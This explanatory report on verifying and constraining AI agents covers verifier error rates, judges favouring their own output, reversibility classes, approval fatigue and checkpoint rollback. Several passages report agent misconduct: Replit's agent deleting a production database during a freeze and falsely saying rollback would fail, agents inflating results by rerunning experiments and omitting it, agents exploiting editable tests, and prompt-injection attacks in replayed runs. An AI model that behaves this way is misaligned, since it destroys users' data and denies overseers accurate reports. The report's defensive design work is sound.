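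| Check | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Verifier that catches 90% of errors | 720 | 20 | 97.3% |
| Verifier that catches 45% of errors | 720 | 110 | 86.7% |
| Two independent verifiers that each catch 90%, both of which must accept | 648 | 2 | 99.7% |

In general, let A be the share of outputs that are right, d the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, and f the share of right outputs that it rejects. The odds that an accepted output is right are

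A/(1 − A) × (1 − f)/(1 − d)

With A at 80%, the odds that an output is right are 4 to 1 before checking. The first verifier multiplies these odds by 9, and the second, which has shared blind spots, by only about 1.6. Eliminating the second verifier's false rejections (f = 0) would hardly help, because still only 87.9% of the accepted outputs would be right. A designer should therefore work on the catch rate first.

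False rejections also matter, because an agent sent back to revise correct work may break it. The first verifier rejects 260 outputs, and 80 of them (31%) are right. The verifier with shared blind spots rejects 170, including the same 80, so if every rejection triggers a revision, nearly half of the revisions (47%) will start from correct work.

The last row of the table holds only if the two verifiers make unrelated errors. If the second is a copy of the first and reaches the same verdicts, the result is the same as with one verifier.

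### How often models make the same errors

Evidence suggests that the errors of different models are strongly related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

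Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using a verifier from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the agent's, and better models may not solve the problem.

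*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which one.

These percentages directly affect how many errors a verifier catches. Suppose a verifier answers each question itself, rejects any answer that differs from its own, and is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions both get wrong, the verifier accepts about 17% of the agent's errors. At 60% agreement it accepts 30%, and at 87% it accepts nearly 44%, close to the verifier in the table that misses 55%.

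Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For a panel of k judges, the effective number of votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

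The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Kohli's simulation of nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the panel's votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

The best single judge did about as well as this panel and clearly better on two other sets of questions. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires a set of right answers. Kohli also counted a verdict on the sentence pairs as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

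### Judges that favour their own output

A model that grades its own work may also be biased towards it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) had models rank answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Because both rankings are of the same answer, differences in answer quality can't explain the bias.

Hiding model names from the judges and changing the scoring rubric both look like weak remedies for the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, and if anything reduced it. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias, and earlier research had found it even with fully objective rubrics.

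More capable models may not be fairer graders. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured other models that came from their own family or behaved similarly. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error.

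*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because it favours its own work. The paper proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

The right remedy depends on why the judge fails. If it favours its own writing, an equally capable but unrelated model should do better. If the question is too hard for it, another model of similar ability will fail in the same way, and the designer needs a test, a query or a person with the relevant knowledge.

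### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build programs by describing them. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run commands without authorisation and panicked when its queries returned no results.

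The agent also told Lemkin that rolling the system back to an earlier state would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

This false report added a danger beyond the deletion itself. The data still existed, but someone who believed the agent might have given up on recovering it, or kept working and overwritten what was left. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims. Listing the available snapshots, or trying a restore into a separate copy, would have been more reliable than asking the agent.

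Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code. The database separation and planning mode limit what an agent can do even when it ignores an instruction. The freeze had apparently been only a text instruction to the agent, as at PocketOS.

An agent's report comes from the same model and context as its work, so it tends to repeat any false belief that caused an error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It described the results accurately but misunderstood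 their cause, and a reader of its report would have had no reason to suspect the set-up.

In other reports, the agent leaves out information it had. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training models. Both struggled and reran almost identical experiments until chance produced better scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but either way, researchers had to check every result.

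An agent's judgment that its work is finished is weak evidence that the work is right. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests of four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. A verifier gives less assurance when the agent is weaker. If the verifier from the first example, with its 90% catch rate, checks this model's work, 87.6% of the accepted work will be right instead of 97.3%.

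### Setting up a check

The first step is to write down, before the task starts, what must be true when it ends. Writing the conditions afterwards makes it easy to accept whatever the agent has produced. It may also be too late to record the original state for comparison. Suppose an agent has to move a booking database to a larger volume. Its conditions might be:

- The production database runs from the new volume.
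- Every booking that existed before the move is still there.
- The old volume and its backups still exist.
- Nothing else in the account has changed.

The last two conditions cover damage that would be missed by testing only whether the agent met its goal, such as the deleted experiment in the run Rahman and colleagues examined.

The second step is to check the resulting state instead of the agent's report. For the database, a program with its own read-only credentials could look up where the new volume is mounted and compare the bookings with a list made before the move. In Jarmak's design, an agent's own statement can only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and the task is marked complete only on evidence from outside the agent.

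A check can fail because the verifier did not run properly on the current version of the work, or because it applied too weak a standard. To guard against the first problem, Jarmak ties each verdict to the exact version of the work, the version of the verifier and the environment in which it ran. If the agent changes anything after passing, it needs a new verdict.

Weak standards are harder to spot because everything appears to pass. If a check only requires that a backup file exists, an empty file will pass. A stronger test restores the backup to a separate database and counts the bookings. An agent that can edit its own tests can make them pass by deleting the ones that fail, so it shouldn't have write access to them. Tentative experiments in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggest that recent models still exploit such gaps.

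Designers can measure a verifier's catch rate by giving it work they know to be wrong, such as a copy of the database with some bookings removed. They should also include work they know to be right, to count false rejections. A random sample of ordinary work is a poor substitute because it contains too few errors. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items has only two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

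The third step is to decide what a rejection triggers. It should at least prevent the task from counting as complete. A warning in the agent's context isn't enough, since agents in failed runs often had contrary evidence and didn't use it. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which stops the work.

If the rejected work is a draft, such as code that nobody has deployed, the agent can try again with the details of the failure. Jarmak treats each new version as a separate candidate, so the record of the earlier rejection remains. Attempts need a limit, because an agent that keeps resubmitting may eventually get a wrong answer past the verifier. If every attempt is wrong and each has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of seven gets through is 52%. If the verifier catches 45% of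 wrong answers instead of 90%, the chance is 80% after two attempts. After a few rejections, the task should go to a person.

On a live system, the agent has already made the wrong change by the time the verifier rejects it, and another attempt may make things worse. It is safer to pause the agent, keep the evidence, and have someone decide whether to restore the earlier state or repair the current one. Checking a permanent deletion afterward can't reverse it, however accurate the check, so such actions need a check before they run, such as human approval.

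## Deciding which actions an agent may take without asking

An agent that waited for approval before reading each file would save little time, so designers need a rule for which actions it can take without asking. One approach is to sort actions by whether someone can undo them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes, along with software that classifies each tool call and can pause it for approval.

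| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
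| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the data.

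### Five actions classified

Applying these definitions to five common actions gives the following classes.

| Action | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | R0 | The read stays R0, but a later call that could send data to an unapproved destination becomes R4 |
| Editing a private file after saving a copy | R1 | Without a confirmed copy, the edit is R4 |
| Making a refundable charge | R2 | If the refund depends on a bank's decision, it is R3 |
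| Deleting a production volume at once, with its backups | R4 | If the host's staff can restore the data, it is R3 |
| Sending an email to a customer | R4 | Saving the email as a private draft is R1 |

The charge can't be R1, because the customer's bank has already acted on it. Even R2 fits only if a refund repairs all the harm. If the charge empties the customer's account and a rent payment fails, a refund doesn't undo the failed payment.

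A call takes the class of its most serious effect. Suppose the host offers a 48-hour soft delete that the agent's own account can cancel. The data can then be restored, which suggests R1. But deleting a production volume also takes the service offline, and Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3. The same soft delete on an unused test volume could be R1.

R4 is the safer default for the email tool, although *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a list of patients' diagnoses. A label attached to the tool would be the same for both emails.

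The classifier handles such differences by checking a call's arguments. It starts with the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers that class only for narrow forms of call specified in advance. For example, it can lower the class for a file-editing tool run as a preview, because a preview changes nothing. Beginning with SELECT, the usual word for a read, isn't enough to qualify a database command, because the command may still call a function that changes data. The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise.

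### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They classified 333 of the tools as R0, meaning the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 (57%) are R4 and only 31 are R1.

The protocol already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads or may destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to classify 481 tools and found that 118 of the classes differed from those in the registry. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a more lenient one for 33. If the agent must ask before using any tool classed R2 or higher, a gate that relied on the hints would let 20 tools run without the approval that their registry classes would require. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the hints cannot mark an action as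 compensable.

These differences don't show which label is right, and the registry's labels have had only a weak check. AI helped draft them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, a co-author. An AI also proposed most of the review ratings, which Sufi then approved in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. The disagreement was greatest in R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. The review kept only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in that class and rated the other 30 higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which depend on where a company uses the tool. A company adopting the registry should therefore verify every R1 label on its own systems.

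Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where their gate would have paused the agent. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the text the agent read. The researchers could tie 29 successful attacks to specific actions.

| Rule | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
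| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more harmful actions than asking before every write, but it didn't reduce the number of approval requests and would have interrupted about one tool call in five. It caught all 11 by treating web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data, since the requested address can carry information out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18 harmful actions. The replay therefore supports checking web requests made after an agent has read data, but it provides little evidence about honest errors such as deleting the wrong volume.

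### Searching for a way back

A fixed label can be wrong for the current state of a system. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have software search for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call. For each domain, a person first writes down which tools undo or offset which others, and gives each entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. The search then scores each step:

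- An exact inverse scores w.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores w(1 − l), where l is the loss it leaves, such as a cancellation fee.
- A step with an irreversible or outside effect scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. With w at 0.9, a step with a loss of 10% scores 0.81 and passes. If another step in the same sequence has a loss of 20%, that step scores 0.72 and POLAR refuses the call.

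Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the actions POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

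Even the airline gains may not come from the search. Kang and colleagues also ran a version restricted to exact inverses, which refused nearly every change because the airline rules contained no exact inverses. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for full POLAR. Weaker agents may do better on these tasks when something stops them from changing bookings. POLAR gives a specific reason for each refusal, which an engineer can check, but it never runs the reversal to confirm that it works.

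Zhai and colleagues offer a theory of why the available actions matter so much. They consider a user who changes the requirements while an agent is working, but the reasoning also applies when someone discovers an error. Reversible actions can usually be undone with little effort or loss. Offsetting a compensable action always involves some effort or loss, and an irreversible action may put the new goal out of reach. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better model might have avoided the action, but it can't make the action easier to undo or offset afterward. That requires changing the tools.

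Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have exactly reversible effects. A task with 12 tools, 9 of which qualify, has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio counts tools rather than calls, so it can mislead if the agent mostly uses the other three.

They also tested a rule that the agent goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new requirements and can't be exactly undone. In simulated tasks, this wasted 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about as good.

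### How carefully people answer approval requests

Asking first protects a system only if the person reads the request and can judge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

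The newer post describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. But indifference alone doesn't easily explain why they refused less often later in a session.

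On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the earlier version of the automatic check missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Developers' accounts of their own habits support this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool treating repeated approval as a lasting preference may be learning from the user's fatigue.

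Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help users block actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who first wrote standing rules saw an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among participants who were asked about every action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

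Some users who stop reading requests supervise the agent by interrupting it instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This is reasonable if they interrupt while the last action can still be undone.

Approval requests often don't make clear what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Some users had switched approval off, and others had seen a command but couldn't tell what it would do. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code that file contains.

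### Asking first or making the action undoable

A simple calculation shows when an undo is worth more than a question. Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, L the harm if it stands, h the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, and a the cost of asking. The expected cost of asking first is

a + q(1 − h)L

If the agent acts without asking, let s be the share of the harm that remains despite the undo, either because nobody notices in time or because the harm comes first. Let u be the cost of undoing. The expected cost is then at most

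q(sL + u)

If a and u are small, the undo is better whenever s is less than 1 − h. To beat a reviewer who stops 13.6% of wrong actions, an undo has to prevent more than 13.6% of the harm, and to beat a careful reviewer who stops 90%, it has to prevent more than 90%. It prevents harm only if someone thinks to use it.

Being able to undo an action can also make agents less cautious. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave 13 agents a tool for restoring what they changed and told them the action was reversible. Agents that had held back on ambiguous requests now acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of the runs where they acted. A user who wasn't told would have no reason to look for an error while it could still be undone. The notice that R1 calls for should therefore come from the harness, which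 can send it every time.

Sometimes the agent can look up the answer, so it needs neither an approval nor an undo. In the same study, a user asked for a change to a record, such as a reservation, and two records matched the description. When the search listed both, 36 older agents went ahead in 20% of runs on average. When it showed one record and a count of two, they went ahead in 54%. The newest Claude and GPT models opened the second record and never acted on a guess. But when the search returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another, those models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. A tool that lists every match can prevent errors that a better model or a hurried reviewer would miss.

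### Moving an action into a safer class

If the class of an action depends on the tools, a designer can often change the class by changing the tools. A soft delete keeps a record of the earlier state, which meets the first condition for R1. To meet the second, the actor must also be able to cancel the deletion. The agent's credentials should not allow it to empty the trash, because a single wrong belief could lead it to delete something and then remove it permanently. The delay before permanent deletion also has to be longer than people take to notice the mistake. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday evening may close before anyone returns to work.

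Drafts postpone an irreversible step. The agent can write and revise an email freely while it remains private, and only sending it is R4. A person can then review the finished message, which is easier to judge than a request to use an email tool.

A preview shows what an action would change without making the change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the predicted changes for a whole plan before running any of it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, so people seem to review plans more carefully than single commands, though many of those rejections may be about preferences and not danger. The state can change after the preview, so the tool should check that the system's state still matches the preview before running the action.

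Staging changes goes further by letting the agent do the work but holding its effects for approval. Abdelwahab describes how users of Railway's platform can collect changes to a project, review the differences and discard any of them before deploying. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this for every file an agent changes. The agent sees its changes, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits those changes, which the agent cannot do. YoloFS prompts the user in advance only about access that it can't undo, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review.

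Staging protects only against the effects it contains. If a program also sends a message or publishes a software release, discarding the file changes won't take that back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about undo buttons: "Reverting a local file does not retract a release." Designers should therefore label an undo button with the consequences it reverses.

Narrow credentials can prevent an agent from deleting something, or confine the deletion to fewer systems, but they don't make a deletion reversible. A token that could manage domains but not volumes would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Approvals can also be narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants using a system called ConLeash could approve emails to addresses at their own company without approving emails to anyone else, and every "Always Allow" had a boundary of this kind. By contrast, many Claude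 Code users have written rules that permit any Python program, which Anthropic regards as essentially equivalent to permitting any command. Boundaries also reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, cut these requests by 84%.

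### Harm before the reversal

The main objection to sorting actions this way is that a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent sets a shop's prices to zero, the old prices are easy to restore. But if the shop loses $200 a minute and nobody notices for 90 minutes, restoring the prices won't recover the $18,000.

Part of the reply is that this change was never R1, because it fails the third condition: customers are outsiders, and they acted on the new prices. This answer is sound but hard to apply, because whoever assigns the class has to foresee that customers will act before anyone corrects the price.

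It also doesn't cover harm that affects no outsiders, such as a reversible change to a test system that leaves fifty engineers unable to work for a day. Waghmare and Sufi accept that even compensable actions can cause serious harm, and they don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity. A designer therefore has to estimate separately how much harm an action could do in the time people usually take to notice and reverse it. If that is more than the company can accept, the agent should ask first, or the tool should limit the size of the change, for example by rejecting any price cut above 20%.

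## Saving checkpoints and rolling back

An agent's edit to a file can be undone only if something saved the earlier version first. That saved state is called a checkpoint, and returning to it is called a rollback. Rolling back is easy on a system that nobody else uses, but on a shared system, returning to Monday's state can also erase what everyone else did on Tuesday. Researchers were working on this problem long before AI agents existed.

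### Undo for system operators

Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable, so engineers should put more effort into recovering from them. They called this approach recovery-oriented computing. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gives the arithmetic behind it. If a system runs for an average time F before it fails and takes an average time R to recover, the share of time it is available is

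F/(F + R)

A system that fails after 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to recover is available 99.0% of the time. Doubling F or halving R raises this to 99.5%. Fox favours faster recovery, partly because a company can measure recovery time directly, while checking a claim that disks last 120 years takes many years of operation. But the formula measures only time. If PocketOS had restored its three-month-old backup within a minute, its availability would have been almost perfect, but it would still have lost three months of bookings.

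*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo tool for people who run email servers, meant to recover both the service and the data. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and finds out two days later that it has been discarding real mail. Restoring a backup would bring back the old filter but lose two days of everyone's email. With the tool, the operator first rewinds the server's whole disk, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the error. The operator can then change anything on the server to fix the problem. Finally, the tool takes everything users did after the snapshot and replays it on the repaired server.

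Replay needs a record of what users asked for. A separate program between the users and the server logged each request, such as delivering a message or renaming a folder, before passing it on. It logged only the requests, because the server might have handled them wrongly. A message that the bad filter discarded was therefore still in the log, and replay could deliver it once the filter was repaired.

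Replay can also contradict what users have already seen. For example, the repaired filter might remove a message that someone read yesterday. The tool therefore compared what each user originally saw with what the replay produced, ignoring newly appearing messages and changes of order. If something the user had seen was missing or different, the tool left an apology and explanation in their mailbox. If a user had filed a message in a folder that no longer existed, it created a replacement inside a folder called "Lost&Found". The tool was also designed to handle cases where someone had deleted a message after reading it and the replay then altered its text. It would normally cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

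Rejected mail had to be handled differently, because a sender who learns that a message has bounced may already have resent it or phoned instead. The tool immediately notified senders that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, but delayed the final rejection, typically for four hours. If an operator fixed the fault within that time, the mail could still be delivered.

Brown and Patterson tested the tool with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. It added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session. They estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three and a half weeks of the log. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage system's own restore command took eight seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so an operator who chose the wrong snapshot couldn't have returned to a later one.

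Replay was the weak point because it ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original activity. Half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to replay, and at that load, an error discovered after a full day would require more than 18 hours of replay. Most of the delay came from opening a new connection for every request, which Brown and Patterson thought they could improve. They left open whether the tool helped real operators. A follow-up by Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) put people in the operator's role and found both benefits and behaviour that needed improvement.

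### What an agent's checkpoint can hold

An agent's checkpoint may include its context and the files, processes and databases it works on. It may also include the agent's long-term memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next.

Software can restore any of these without the others, and a mismatch can cause new errors. If it restores only the files, the agent may assume that its edits are still there. If it restores only the context, the agent will find changes it has no record of making.

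Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore context and files together. Their system, published in August, works as follows:

1. Before each decision by the model, the software saves the context and records any changes to the files in the agent's working directory.
2. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it calls a rewind tool.
3. The tool lists the earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each one.
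4. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which assumption turned out to be false.
5. The software restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.
6. The agent continues from there. The software doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, so a message sent during those steps won't go out twice.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program library and then build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The catalogue program overwrote those six with valid images if it was run with the wrong setting. An agent that couldn't rewind tried to recreate the files but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. An agent that started over after each failure got the files back 26 times, but lost its finished repairs each time and never completed the task. An agent using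 AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and chose the right setting.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind; the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
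| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewind at all. An agent that gets back its old context but not its old files seems particularly badly off.

They also took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the same point. The agent recovered in 4 of them without rewind and in 15 with it, so even with a full rewind it failed in 70% of them.

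The large gain on the 82 tasks probably overstates what rewind would add elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built this set, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, rewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%, though starting over lowered it to 70.8%. In the 82-task set, a program also reported the first requirement the agent had failed after each submission. Agents on live systems rarely get such clear signals, and an agent that hasn't noticed its error won't ask to rewind. AgentRewind also can't restore a running process or a remote database, because it covers only the working directory.

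### Keeping the lesson from a failed attempt

Rolling back without the note worked poorly because a rollback that restores everything gives the model exactly the text that led to its error. Zhuang and colleagues had set the model to choose its most probable output each time, so it would tend to make the same choice again. Even a model with some randomness gets no new information that would lead it to choose differently.

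*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that keeps the lessons in a memory outside the checkpoints and relies less on the agent to notice trouble. A reviewing model examines the run every few steps, or sooner if the last review raised concerns or the agent requests a rollback. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system chooses a checkpoint, extracts lessons from the steps it is about to discard, and restores the environment and context.

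Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3. An ordinary agent completed 67.9% of the tasks. Reflection without rollback raised this to 70.5%, rollback without retained lessons to 69.4%, and the full method to 76.8%. A version that had both parts but reviewed the run at fixed intervals reached only 69.0%. Either the timing of reviews matters a great deal or the results vary by several points from run to run. Averaged over three sets of tasks, the full method beat the best alternative by 3.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the model.

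Retained notes can also mislead the agent. If it finds a key, gets stuck and returns to a checkpoint from before it found the key, the note "I have the key" is now false, but "the key was in the kitchen drawer" is still useful. Yu and colleagues therefore exclude the agent's current state from the retained memory. They store milestones from abandoned attempts as history, and the agent is supposed to recheck anything that depended on an action the rollback has undone.

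Long-term memory raises the same problem over weeks instead of minutes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to repairing them. It calls rollback the rarest capability. Deleting a false memory may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or turned it into a routine. To find those copies, the software needs a record of where each entry came from.

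Rolling back the entire memory can reverse a user's decisions. If a user withdrew a permission on Tuesday, restoring Monday's memory could bring it back. It would also undo any deletion the user requested on Tuesday. Permissions and deletion requests therefore belong in a separate store that no rollback changes.

### What Claude Code and Replit save

Two widely used coding agents create checkpoints automatically, but they save different things.

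| | Claude Code | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves | At each user prompt | At milestones, such as a finished feature, and before fixing a critical problem |
| Files | Those the agent changed with its editing tools | All project files |
| Conversation | Restored if the user chooses | Restored |
| Databases | Not covered | Development database only if the user selects it; production database through a separate process |

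Anthropic's Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days. Rewinding can't undo changes made by shell commands, which is the largest gap because agents use them constantly. It also misses most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) and skips files that are links to other files. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each prompt, so an agent that works for three hours on one prompt has no checkpoints during that time. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control as well.

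The user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code keeps the record of what went wrong, but the conversation then describes edits that no longer exist. Restoring both removes that record too, but Claude Code then puts the original prompt back in the input box, where the user can add a warning before sending it again. For developers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a function that restores files but not the conversation.

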